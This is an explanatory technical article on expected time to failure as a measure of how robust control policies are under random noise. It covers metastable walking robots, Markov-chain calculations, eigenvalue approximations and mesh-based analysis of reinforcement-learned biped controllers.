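# Expected time to failure as a measure of how robust a learned policy is under noise

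## What expected time to failure measures and where the idea comes from

Expected time to failure is the average time a system under random disturbance works before it first fails. Researchers in control and machine learning use it to compare policies, which are rules, now often learned, for choosing an action from what the agent observes. It suits systems that run well for a long time but eventually fail.

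The idea came into robotics with machines that walk over uneven ground. Suppose a two-legged robot meets a new random slope at every step, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Most slopes lie near the average, and the robot can handle them. But a Gaussian has no largest value, so every step carries some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of a slope that no controller could handle. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) points out that such a robot will eventually fall with probability one. It is therefore not strictly "stable", but "unstable" is misleading for a machine that may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it falls. The paper borrows the term "metastable" from physics for a system that stays near its normal behaviour for a long time but is certain to leave it eventually. Metastable walkers can differ enormously in how long they last, and the expected time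 to failure measures that difference.

Whether a fall is certain depends on the extremes of the noise. In their simulations, Byl and Tedrake limited the slopes to within 10° of the mean to avoid pathological cases. One of their models is a spoked wheel that rolls down an average slope of 8°, so the limit still allows climbs of up to 2°. By their equation of motion, a wheel at its usual speed stalls on a 2° climb. With a much tighter limit, the wheel would roll forever and its expected time to failure would be infinite.

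### Definitions

Let time run in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and let $s_t$ be the state of the system at step $t$, for instance the angles and speeds of a robot's legs. The policy $\pi$ picks the action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the noise, the random disturbance at that step. Policy and system joined in this loop form the closed-loop system. The safe region $C$ is the set of states in which the system counts as not having failed, and the time to failure is the first step at which a run is outside it:

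$$T = \min\{t : s_t \notin C\}.$$

The failure time $T$ is random because two runs of the same policy from the same start are subject to different noise. The survival function $S(t) = P(T > t)$ is the probability that a run has not failed through step $t$. The hazard rate $h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t)$ is the probability that a run fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed before step $t$.

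Much work on safe control looks at one point of the survival function. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, puts an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps, which is $1 - S(K)$. The expected time to failure uses the whole curve:

$$E[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} S(t).$$

The formula holds because $T$ equals the number of steps, counting from $t = 0$, at which a run has not yet failed. For example, a run that fails at step 5 is safe for five steps, 0 to 4. Step $t$ adds one to this count if the run is still safe then and zero otherwise, so on average it adds $S(t)$, the probability of still being safe at step $t$. Summing these averages over all steps gives the formula.

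The simplest case is a constant hazard rate $p$. Then $S(t) = (1-p)^t$ and the sum is $1/p$, so a robot with one chance in 10,000 of falling at each step lasts 10,000 steps on average. This case matters because metastable systems have a constant hazard rate once they have settled into their usual pattern, as *First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) shows. The paper also derives the standard deviation of $T$, $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, which is almost as large as the mean when $p$ is small. A single run can therefore last much less or much more than the expected time. About 63% of runs fail before reaching the mean, and nearly 10% fail in the first tenth of it. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020) reports a similarly wide spread for a learned controller under random pushes, with a mean of 85 footsteps and a standard deviation of 80 over 2,500 simulated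 runs.

When the hazard rate is not constant, the mean can be a very poor measure of robustness. For example, one policy might have a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step, while another fails at the first step in nine runs out of ten and lasts about 10,000 steps on average in the rest. Both have an expected time to failure of roughly 1,000 steps, but the first has a 61% chance of surviving 500 steps and the second has about a 10% chance.

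A system that is certain to fail can still have an infinite expected time to failure. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets one coin at a time at fair odds is certain to go broke, but the expected number of bets is infinite. If, from every safe state, the system has probability at least $q$ of failing within the next $k$ steps, then $S(nk) \le (1-q)^n$ and the expected time is at most $k/q$. *Transition Path Sampling Using Koopman Operators and Exit-Time Optimal Control* (2026) proves a similar result in continuous time for controlled diffusions, which are systems steered by a control and continuously perturbed by noise. Under its regularity assumptions, the system leaves any suitable bounded region in finite expected time under every admissible control, so a better policy in that class can postpone failure but not prevent it.

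### Four choices behind the number

An expected time to failure is meaningful only when we specify what counts as failure, where runs start, what the noise is, and the unit of time. Each choice can change the result by orders of magnitude or change which policy lasts longest.

Of these, the definition of failure matters most. In *Output Aiming Control*, Meerkov and Runolfsson (1987) consider a missile that random torques twist about its long axis. Its state consists of the deflection of the control surfaces, the roll rate and the roll angle. If the safe region limits all three, no linear controller can raise the expected time to failure above a certain ceiling, at least in the weak-noise limit that their theory covers. If it limits only the roll angle, which is what the missile's task requires, the ceiling disappears. The size of the region matters too. For the tip of a flexible robot arm,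 their ceiling on the logarithm of the expected time grows with the square of the permitted error, so doubling that error quadruples the ceiling.

Expected time to failure depends heavily on the starting state in some systems and hardly at all in others. Byl and Tedrake found that their spoked wheel had almost the same expected time from every starting speed they considered. Their two-legged model, the compass gait, was far more sensitive to how it started. On a perfectly even slope, it walks indefinitely from a good start and falls within one to four steps from a bad one. On random slopes, the expected time is nearly the same for all the good starts, because the effect of the starting state fades within a few steps. This justifies quoting a single figure for the whole system, averaged over the quasi-stationary distribution (the distribution over states to which runs settle, given that they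 have not failed). That figure leaves out falls that happen before a run settles, which may be a good share of all falls for a robot that someone has to set down and start by hand.

Expected time to failure depends on the pattern of the noise as well as its size. Byl and Tedrake also simulated a compass gait with a motor at the hip, on ground whose profile repeated every seven metres. Laboratory robots that circle on a boom also walk on a repeating track. With a policy that accounted for only the next step, the simulated walker often settled into a recurring pattern of footholds after surviving the first lap, and then walked on indefinitely. On ground with a similar spread of heights but a new random height at each step, a policy given only the statistics of the terrain did poorly. On the repeating track, good policies all had expected times too large to tell apart, so the measure was a poor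 way to compare them.

Time to failure can be measured in steps, seconds or distance covered. Byl and Tedrake note that their method handles any of these by adding up the duration or length of each step instead of counting it as one. The choice of unit can change which of two policies ranks higher. A robot that takes 1,000 half-second steps before falling lasts 500 seconds, while a slower one that takes 800 steps of 0.8 seconds lasts 640. A robot that stands still may never fall, and only a measure in distance would show that it goes nowhere. For cars, Saglam and Byl suggest counting intersections or miles between accidents. They also count the step on which the system fails, as the definition of $T$ above does, so a robot that falls on its first step has a time of one, not zero.

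### Noise in observations, in actions and in the environment

Noise can enter the loop at three places. Observation noise corrupts what the policy receives, so that it acts on $s_t$ plus an error. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) models this as a random map from the true state to an observed one. Observation noise causes failure only when it makes the policy take a wrong action, so a policy that always took the same action would be unaffected. Action noise makes the executed action differ from the chosen one, for example when a motor delivers slightly more torque than the controller commanded. Environmental noise acts on the system directly, through slopes, gusts or pushes.

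The failures can look different. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports average steps to failure along with success rates. In one of its simulated environments, 30% observation noise cut the success rate by nearly 40%. In another, the agent failed only by reaching the wrong symbol, which is more a misreading of the task than a loss of control. The distinction between the kinds of failure also depends on what the policy can observe. When Byl and Tedrake gave their motorised walker the height of the next foothold, its expected time to failure rose from about 76 steps to 12,000 on equally rough terrain, where step heights varied with a standard deviation of one centimetre.

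In a linear system with weak noise, the expected time to failure that a controller can achieve depends on where the noise enters. Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control*, showed that a controller can make this time arbitrarily long if the noise acts only through channels on which the control also acts. Noise added to the actions meets this condition by construction. Noise that reaches parts of the system on which the control does not act directly may limit the achievable time. Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control of systems subject to measurement noise*, proved that measurement errors also limit it, and derived the bound. Achieving arbitrarily long times is partly an idealisation, since longer times require stronger feedback. Byl and Tedrake doubted that a walking robot could cancel its disturbances in this way, because its energy budget and motors are limited.

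### Other names, and the history

Expected time to failure has a different name in almost every field that uses it. Physicists and chemists call it mean first-passage time, and Saglam and Byl give first hitting time as a synonym for first-passage time. In the theory of controlled diffusions it is the mean exit time, and *On the asymptotic of exit problems for controlled Markov diffusion processes* (2018) describes maximising it as a standard formulation of the control problem. Control engineers have called it residence time, and reliability engineers call it mean time to failure. These terms are mostly interchangeable, because reaching the set of failed states is the same event as leaving the safe region.

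A computed mean failure time also depends on whether runs are cut off at a fixed horizon and on which point counts as failure. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) sets the exit time to the end of a fixed horizon if the system is still safe then. The average of these capped times is a restricted mean, which is smaller than the true expected time whenever some runs outlast the horizon. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the law of that name, which gives the mean time a particle moved by random noise takes to pass from one valley of an energy landscape to another. A particle that has just reached the ridge between them is about as likely to roll back as to roll over, so the mean time to reach the ridge is only about half the mean time to cross it.

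The subject began with that particle. By the 1880s chemists knew that reaction rates depend exponentially on temperature. The explanation that emerged was that a molecule sits in an energy valley until random thermal motion carries it over the barrier. *Reaction-rate theory* (Hänggi, Talkner and Borkovec, 1990) traces the mathematics through several independent discoveries. Pontryagin, Andronov and Vitt calculated mean first-passage times for one-dimensional noisy motion in 1933. Kramers published his treatment of escape over a barrier in 1940 without citing them.

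Physicists took the landscape as given, but in the 1980s Meerkov and Runolfsson turned the calculation into a design problem, which they called aiming control. The task was to choose a feedback law that keeps the system inside a prescribed region for longer, on average, than a prescribed period. Their examples were missiles and robot arms, and their mathematics covered linear systems in the limit of weak noise.

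Walking machines are nonlinear, and the disturbances they face are not always weak. Before 2008, the usual analysis of a gait treated it as an ideal repeating cycle and examined whether small deviations from the cycle die out. In *Metastable Walking on Stochastically Rough Terrain* (2008), Byl and Tedrake objected that real machines have no such cycle, because the ground differs at every step even in a careful laboratory. They proposed expected time to failure as the measure of a gait's stability. Byl's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Metastable legged-robot locomotion*, recommended that controllers optimise it. The 2009 paper concluded that robots should be designed using a performance measure that reflects how long they keep walking rather than how closely they follow a reference trajectory.

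Later work applied the measure to learned policies. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) used it on neural-network controllers for a simulated biped, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase "expected time to failure" for a policy that filters out unsafe actions. Claims about what it measures have also broadened. Byl and Tedrake offered it as a measure of "stochastic stability" for a machine on terrain of known statistics, whereas *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes earlier work as having used it to quantify robustness, for systems with expected times as high as $10^{15}$ steps. Robustness ordinarily includes tolerance of unplanned disturbances, which an expected time calculated under one distribution of noise does not by itself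 measure. A figure as large as $10^{15}$ steps can only come from a calculation on a model, because nobody could watch a robot take that many steps.

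## Calculating the expected time from a Markov chain

Most calculations of expected time to failure treat the closed-loop system as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. A policy without memory gives such a chain directly if the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise. If the policy stores past observations, or the wind blows in long gusts, the state must also include the memory or the wind. Byl and Tedrake restricted their walkers to forward steps because a robot that stepped backwards would return to a slope it had already crossed, and its next state would then depend on past terrain too.

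### The recursion

Suppose the system has a finite number of safe states, and treat all failed states as a single state that a run never leaves. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that a run in safe state $i$ is in safe state $j$ one step later. Row $i$ of $Q$ adds up to the probability of surviving the next step, and 1 minus this sum is the probability of failing at that step.

Let $m_i$ be the expected time to failure from state $i$. The next step always counts as one. After it, the run has either failed, and adds nothing more, or reached some safe state $j$, from which it lasts another $m_j$ steps on average. Therefore

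$$m_i = 1 + \sum_j Q_{ij}\, m_j .$$

This gives one linear equation for each safe state. In matrix form the equations are $m = \mathbf{1} + Qm$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and their solution is

$$m = (I - Q)^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

The inverse exists as long as a run can eventually reach failure from every safe state. It equals $I + Q + Q^2 + \dots$, and row $i$ of $Q^n$ adds up to the probability that a run from $i$ is still safe after $n$ steps. The matrix formula therefore sums the survival function for every starting state at once. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the inverse is the average number of steps that a run from $i$ spends in $j$ before it fails.

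### An example with three states

Take a system with a centre, an edge and a failed state. From the centre, it stays there with probability 0.99 and moves to the edge with probability 0.01. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
\begin{aligned} m_{\text{centre}} &= 1 + 0.99\,m_{\text{centre}} + 0.01\,m_{\text{edge}}, \\ m_{\text{edge}} &= 1 + 0.9\,m_{\text{centre}}. \end{aligned}$$

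The first equation simplifies to $m_{\text{centre}} = 100 + m_{\text{edge}}$. Putting this into the second gives $m_{\text{edge}} = 910$, and so $m_{\text{centre}} = 1{,}010$. The inverse matrix shows where the steps go:

$$(I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 10 \\ 900 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One in ten visits to the edge ends in failure, so a run makes ten visits to the edge on average. A run that starts in the centre spends an average of 100 steps there before each visit, for a total of 1,000 steps in the centre and 10 at the edge. A run that starts at the edge skips the first stay in the centre, so it is 100 steps shorter on average.

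These results depend heavily on small probabilities. If the centre also had a direct 1 in 1,000 chance of failure at each step, taken from its chance of staying put, the expected time from the centre would drop from 1,010 steps to 505. By contrast, raising the edge's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers it only from 1,010 to 918. In a model of a robust policy, the probabilities of the rarest transitions must therefore be accurate relative to their size, because even a small absolute error can halve the expected time.

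### The second-largest eigenvalue

The vector $m$ has one entry for each safe state. A model of a walking robot may have hundreds of thousands of safe states, but a single number can often replace all the entries. The full transition matrix, which includes the failed state, has 1 as its largest eigenvalue because a run that reaches the failed state stays there. Its other eigenvalues are those of $Q$, so its second-largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$.

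The eigenvector that goes with $\lambda_2$, scaled to add up to 1, is the quasi-stationary distribution $\phi$:

$$\phi\, Q = \lambda_2\, \phi .$$

If the starting states of many runs follow $\phi$, then at every step a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the remaining runs survive, and the states of the survivors again follow $\phi$. A finite chain has exactly one such distribution if a run can get from any safe state to any other. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) credits this result to Darroch and Seneta.

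The distribution describes only survivors, so it can differ slightly from what one might expect. Saglam and Byl consider a coin that lands heads 1% of the time and is tossed until two heads come up in a row. Among games still in progress, the last toss was tails in 99.01% of cases rather than 99%, because some games whose last toss was heads have just ended.

A run that starts from $\phi$ has a constant hazard rate of $1-\lambda_2$, so its expected time is

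$$M = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

This is exact for runs that start from the quasi-stationary distribution. For other starts it is an approximation, and the remaining eigenvalues determine how good it is. If the eigenvalues are all distinct, the survival function from state $i$ has the form

$$S_i(n) = a_i \lambda_2^n + b_i \lambda_3^n + \dots,$$

where the coefficients depend on the starting state. Summing over $n$ gives $m_i = a_i/(1-\lambda_2) + b_i/(1-\lambda_3) + \dots$. When $\lambda_2$ is very close to 1 and the others are well below it in size, the first term supplies almost all of the total. The later terms describe the influence of the starting state, which fades within a few steps. Saglam and Byl (2015), in *Metastable Markov chains*, compare $\lambda_2$ to what control engineers call a dominant pole, the part of a system's response that dies away most slowly.

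In the three-state example, the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 0.99\lambda - 0.009 = 0$, which gives $\lambda_2 \approx 0.99901$ and $\lambda_3 \approx -0.009$, so $1/(1-\lambda_2)$ is about 1,009 steps. In the quasi-stationary distribution, a run spends 99.01% of its time at the centre and 0.99% at the edge. Weighting the expected times to failure from the centre (1,010 steps) and the edge (910 steps) by these shares also gives about 1,009. The coefficient $a_i$ is almost exactly 1 for the centre and about 0.90 for the edge. The approximation is therefore very accurate for a run that starts at the centre, but 11% too high for one that starts at the edge, where one run in ten fails immediately.

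Saglam and Byl propose a "memory constant" to check whether a system forgets its start quickly enough:

$$\frac{1-\lambda_2}{1-|\lambda_3|}.$$

The system takes roughly $1/(1-|\lambda_3|)$ steps to forget its starting state. Dividing this time by the expected time to failure gives about 0.001 in the three-state example. If the ratio is near 1, many runs fail before they settle, so the quasi-stationary distribution describes only the few that last unusually long.

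### How failure times spread around the mean

Because this hazard rate is constant, the failure time is geometric, and a run survives $n$ steps with probability $\lambda_2^n$. When $M$ is large, the chance of lasting $c$ times the mean is close to $e^{-c}$ for any system. For the three-state example, this gives the following figures.

| Steps | Share of the mean | Runs that have failed |
|---|---|---|
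| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 101 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 700 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,009 | 1 | 63% |
| 2,323 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 4,645 | 4.6 | 99% |

Half of all runs end before 70% of the mean time to failure, because a few very long runs pull the mean up. For a robot to finish a task of $n$ steps with 99% probability, its expected time to failure must be about $100n$ steps.

*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that if runs start from the quasi-stationary distribution, the last safe state before failure is independent of the time of failure. The same holds for the kind of failure, if the model distinguishes several. Failures in the first hundred steps are then a fair sample of how the system fails in general, so an engineer can study them without waiting for later ones. This does not apply to runs that fail while they are still settling into the quasi-stationary distribution.

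### The rimless wheel

Byl and Tedrake applied the method to their spoked wheel, which they call a rimless wheel, on random slopes with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°. The state of the wheel at each step is a single number, its speed when a spoke is vertical. Speed varies continuously, so they approximated it with a mesh of 250 values between 0.01 and 2.5 radians per second, and added a failed state for a wheel too slow to complete its next step. For each speed in the mesh, they calculated the next speed on each of 601 slopes. When the result fell between two mesh values, they divided its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one.

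The second-largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is 0.999998446, which corresponds to an expected time of about 643,600 steps. The third is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed halves with every step, and less than 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. The recursion gives expected times between 641,000 and 644,000 steps across the whole range of starting speeds, which confirms that a single number is enough here.

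The calculation required about 150,000 single steps of the wheel, fewer than one average run would take. This advantage grows with robustness, because a longer expected time does not require a larger mesh. Byl calculated an expected time of 185,000 steps for one unpowered version of the compass gait and estimated that a simulation would take 1.4 hours on average to produce one fall.

The matrix also shows that most failures happen when a wheel rolling at an ordinary speed meets one exceptionally bad slope, rather than after a gradual loss of speed. In the three-state example, by contrast, every failure passes through the edge.

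Dividing probability between neighbouring mesh values can distort the expected time, because it adds a little noise that the real system does not have. Rounding errors also matter when failure is extremely rare, because $\lambda_2$ is then very close to 1 and the formula subtracts it from 1. In Byl and Tedrake's calculation, the largest eigenvalue should have been exactly 1 but was accurate only to within $10^{-14}$, and they considered expected times above about $10^{14}$ steps beyond what their software could compute. A figure of $10^{15}$ steps therefore needs higher precision or a method that avoids this subtraction. The same procedure works for learned policies if the mesh covers the states they visit.

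### When a single number fails

The eigenvalue formula can be very wrong, as in the case of a draining battery. Suppose a robot starts with 1,000 units of charge, uses one unit per step and fails when it runs out. The recursion correctly gives 1,000 steps, but every eigenvalue of $Q$ is zero, so $1/(1-\lambda_2)$ gives one step. The formula fails because the robot never settles into a lasting pattern. Its hazard rate is zero for 999 steps and then jumps to 1.

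A long expected time therefore does not prove that a system is metastable. If a computer server works faster than new requests arrive and clients never resend requests, a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length. This can take a long time even though the queue is not metastable. If clients resend requests that time out, the extra load can keep the queue full. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 9.5. After a 200-second burst of traffic, its queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds. They used a continuous-time Markov chain to calculate the expected time for a full queue to return to its usual length. This time rose sharply once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests. Here the metastable state is the undesirable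 one, in which the queue stays full, so a longer expected time means a slower recovery.

The single number is also misleading when the starting state affects a system for too long. Saglam and Byl describe a traveller who wanders at random among eight European cities, preferring the larger ones, until reaching Istanbul. The memory constant is 0.37. The eigenvalue formula gives 7.5 days, while the true expected times range from 1.3 days for Athens to 10.7 for Madrid. When they raised the population of Paris to a billion, the traveller tended to get stuck there, and the memory constant fell to about 0.0001. The formula then gave 10,823 days, which was within 2% of the true value for five of the seven starting cities. But the expected time from Athens was still one day, and from Kiev it was 2,121. So even a very small memory constant does not guarantee that the formula works for every start,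 because some starts may lead to failure before the system settles.

Some systems can settle in more than one way. Suppose a walking policy has two gaits, with expected times to failure of 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and almost never switches between them. The second-largest eigenvalue reflects the better gait. If half of all runs settle into each, 32% fail within 1,000 steps, but a geometric law with a mean of 100,000 predicts only 1%. The other eigenvalues contain the missing information. Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues (2000) proved in *Metastability and Low Lying Spectra in Reversible Markov Chains* that each metastable state has its own eigenvalue, whose distance from 1 is essentially the inverse of the mean time to leave that state. Their proof covers reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. Berglund (2023) showed in *Reducing metastable continuous-space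 Markov chains to Markov chains on a finite set* that a system with $N$ metastable states has $N$ eigenvalues extremely close to 1 and can be approximated by a chain with only $N$ states. For a policy with several gaits, such a small chain is a better summary than one expected time.

Periodic behaviour also produces several eigenvalues close to 1 in size, some of them complex. Byl found this for a walker that had settled into a cycle of footholds on a repeating track. The surviving runs never reach a fixed distribution, because their position in the cycle depends on when they started. The memory constant is then close to 1, which somewhat overstates how much the starting point affects the expected time. If falls are rare, starting elsewhere in the cycle changes that time by no more than about one cycle.

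A mesh can give a finite expected time when the true value is infinite. The gambler at fair odds has an infinite expected time to ruin, and Méléard and Villemonais's results imply that no quasi-stationary distribution exists in this case. But if the mesh stops at 100 coins and the gambler always loses the next bet there, the recursion gives an expected time of 199 bets from one coin. Stopping at 1,000 coins gives 1,999 bets. If the expected time keeps growing as the mesh gets wider, the true value may be infinite.

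### Expected time as a value function

For many systems a mesh is impractical, because there are too many states or nobody has a good model. Byl and Tedrake pointed out that reinforcement learning can be used instead. A policy's value function gives the average total reward the policy will collect from each state. If the reward is 1 for every step taken from a safe state and 0 after failure, the total reward is the time to failure. The value function is then $m$, and the recursion is its Bellman equation.

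Temporal-difference learning estimates a value function from observed transitions. After a step from state $i$ to state $j$, it adjusts its current estimate $V$ by

$$V(i) \leftarrow V(i) + \alpha\,[\,1 + V(j) - V(i)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $V$ is zero for the failed state. The method needs no equations of motion, and it can learn from runs that have not yet failed. A variant called least-squares temporal-difference learning collects the data first and solves for all the values together. With a finite list of states and one-step data, this means counting how often each transition occurred and using the frequencies in place of $Q$. Byl and Tedrake suggested that it could measure the expected time of a real robot without a model.

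The least-squares method can need far less data than averaging complete runs. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, tested it on a row of $n$ states in which a run moves at most one place at a time, tends to stay near the middle and fails at either end. The expected time from the middle grows exponentially with $n$, so averaging complete runs takes exponentially many steps. The least-squares method reached a fixed relative accuracy with a number of transitions that grew no faster than $n^3$. Failure is rare because it takes many moves towards an end, but each move between neighbouring states has a probability of at least 13%, so a modest amount of data is enough to estimate it well.

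The method requires data with enough transitions from every part of the safe region, including states that the system seldom visits. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting states in proportion to how often the system normally visits them, the error grew exponentially again, and with 80 states the equations usually had no unique solution. An experimenter would therefore have to deliberately start the system close to failure, which is easy in a simulator but risky with a physical robot. The method also requires that failure be reachable through a series of fairly likely steps. It would help much less with the rimless wheel, because most of the wheel's failures come from one very unlikely slope, and the data would have to include such slopes. Cheng and Weare add that the version that updates after every step converges very slowly when failure is rare.

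Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. The value of a policy is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t S(t),$$

which is the expected time to failure if every run also had a chance $1-\gamma$ of being stopped at each step. Cheng and Weare avoid discounting and note that it generally makes the estimation easier. But it also hides differences between robust policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can have a value above 100. A policy with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 has a value of 91, and one with a hazard of 1 in 100,000 has a value of 99.9. A hundredfold difference in expected time has become a difference of 10%. To keep such policies apart, $1/(1-\gamma)$ has to be at least comparable to the expected times themselves.

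Discounting can also distinguish between policies with similar mean times to failure. The policy that fails at the first step in nine runs out of ten has almost the same expected time as the one with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first policy has a value of only about 11, compared with about 91 for the second, because discounting gives most weight to surviving the first hundred steps or so.

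## Failure times computed for learned controllers

The rimless wheel is easy to mesh because its state is a single number. A two-legged robot with knees has ten or more state variables, and a grid with ten values for each of twelve variables would have $10^{12}$ points. In the mid-2010s Saglam and Byl avoided building a full grid by meshing only the states that a robot reaches under a given controller. *Tractable Quantification of Metastability for Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Saglam, 2015) describes the method in full for hand-designed controllers. Byl's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, applied it to learned policies in 2019 and 2020.

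### Building the mesh

The method needs a simulator, a fixed policy and a finite set of disturbances, such as pushes of several sizes. It samples the robot's state once per stride, for example each time the left foot lands, and treats everything between samples as one transition.

1. Start a list with the failed state and one or more states that the robot visits in ordinary walking.
2. Take a safe state from the list, start the simulator there, and run the policy until the next landing under one of the disturbances. Do this for every disturbance in the set.
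3. If the robot falls, record a transition to the failed state.
4. If it lands farther than a threshold distance $d$ from every state on the list, add the new state. Otherwise, record a transition to the nearest state already there.
5. Continue until every safe state on the list has gone through step 2.

The result is a table with the next state for every pair of state and disturbance. It contains no probabilities yet. If disturbance $w$ has probability $P(w)$, the transition probabilities are

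$$Q_{ij} = \sum_w P(w)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{next}(i,w) = j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue formula then gives the expected time to failure.

Building the table for a mesh of $N$ safe states and $K$ disturbances takes $NK$ simulated strides. An engineer can then change the disturbance probabilities and recalculate the expected time to failure without simulating more strides.

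The distance in step 4 has to combine angles with angular speeds. Saglam divided each variable by its standard deviation across the mesh, so no variable dominates merely because of its units.

### Why the policy must keep to a small part of the state space

The list stops growing only if the robot keeps landing close to states it has already visited. How long it gets depends on the dimension $n$ of the set of reachable states, because the number of mesh states grows roughly as

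$$N \propto d^{-n}.$$

Halving the threshold multiplies the number of mesh points by $2^n$, where $n$ is the dimension of the set of reachable states. The factor is 8 if that set is three-dimensional and 4,096 if it fills a twelve-dimensional space. Some researchers call $n$ a fractal dimension because it need not be a whole number.

A controller can make $n$ small. Saglam's simplest example is a walker with massless legs and one motor, which sets the angle between the legs. Its state consists of two angles and two speeds. If the motor always brings the legs to the same angle and holds them still before landing, only two of these four variables remain free. A five-link biped with four motors has ten state variables, but under controllers of this kind its landing states lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

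Those controllers followed reference trajectories by design, and it was unclear whether meshing would also work for a neural network trained by trial and error, which has no such design. Talele and Byl, in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, expected that it would. They argued that training cannot explore any sizeable volume of a high-dimensional space, so a policy that walks well must be steering the robot back into the small part it has learned to handle. This argument is plausible for the conditions of training but weaker for a push that the policy never met there.

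### A biped trained with and without pushes

Talele and Byl tested the idea on a simulated 70 kg biped with a torso, two thighs and two shins that moved only in a vertical plane. They trained its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding forward speed and slightly penalising motor effort. During testing the policy always took its most likely action, so the pushes were the only source of randomness.

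One policy, trained on flat ground without any pushes, walked without falling when left undisturbed but never settled into a repeating gait. Its landing states moved chaotically within a bounded region, and three combinations of variables accounted for 94% of their variation. A stability analysis that starts from a repeating cycle could not be applied to this policy.

The test pushes applied 1,000 newtons to the torso, forwards or backwards, at one of two moments in the gait cycle. Each lasted 0.008 seconds, enough to change the speed of a 70 kg body by about 0.11 metres per second. With a threshold of 0.6, the mesh had 28,757 states. The expected time to failure was about 32 when 60% of gait cycles included a push, and about 117 when 20% did.

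Talele and Byl give both figures in "steps", but one transition in their mesh is a full gait cycle of two footsteps. The robot therefore lasted about 64 footsteps, or 16 seconds, in the harsher test and about a minute in the milder one. It withstood an average of 19 pushes in the harsher test and 23 in the milder one. These numbers would be equal if each push had the same fixed chance of causing a fall, regardless of earlier pushes. They are close, so most of the risk of falling came from individual pushes, and pushes in quick succession added a little.

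A second policy was trained with the same reward but with random pushes, about three per gait cycle. Under the harsher test, its expected time to failure was about 10,467 cycles, or nearly an hour and a half, more than 300 times that of the policy trained without pushes. Its mesh was far smaller, with 857 states at the same threshold. Building that mesh took about 4,300 simulated gait cycles, fewer than half the number in an average run before failure.

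The dimension of the mesh fell from 4.23 to 3.25, but both estimates are rough because each comes from only three thresholds, the largest no more than 1.4 times the smallest. The comparison of failure times does not show how much training with pushes helps on average, because Talele and Byl trained several policies for each training condition and analysed the one with the highest reward. They also tested the two selected policies with the sort of push that one of them had been trained with.

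They then took the policy trained with pushes and tested it on a set of 20 pushes, some stronger than any in training. Its expected time to failure depended heavily on which pushes could occur.

| Possible pushes | Cycles with a push | Expected time (gait cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Two forward pushes of 600 N | 40% | Infinite |
| Two backward pushes of 600 N | 40% | Infinite |
| All four of these | 40% | 32,260 |
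| 16 pushes, none in the first 0.1 s of the cycle | 2% | About 958,000 |
| All 20 pushes | 2% | About 4,900 |

An infinite time here means that no sequence of the permitted pushes leads from the mesh's ordinary walking states to a fall. Neither forward nor backward pushes alone could make the robot fall, but a combination of the two could. The last two rows show that timing matters. The robot fell about once per 4,900 cycles, during which it received about 98 pushes, about 20 of them in the first tenth of a second of a cycle. Pushes at other times almost never made it fall, so roughly one early push in 20 did. Some strong pushes were less dangerous than weaker ones that came at a worse moment.

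### Training a policy to be easier to mesh

The mesh of the policy trained without pushes had grown to nearly 29,000 states with only five possible disturbances, counting the absence of a push as one. A finer mesh or a longer list of pushes would soon have become impractical. In *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gillen and Byl proposed changing the policy instead. They divided the total reward of each training run by an estimate $D$ of the dimension of its path through the state space:

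$$\text{maximise}\quad E\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\sum_t r_t\right].$$

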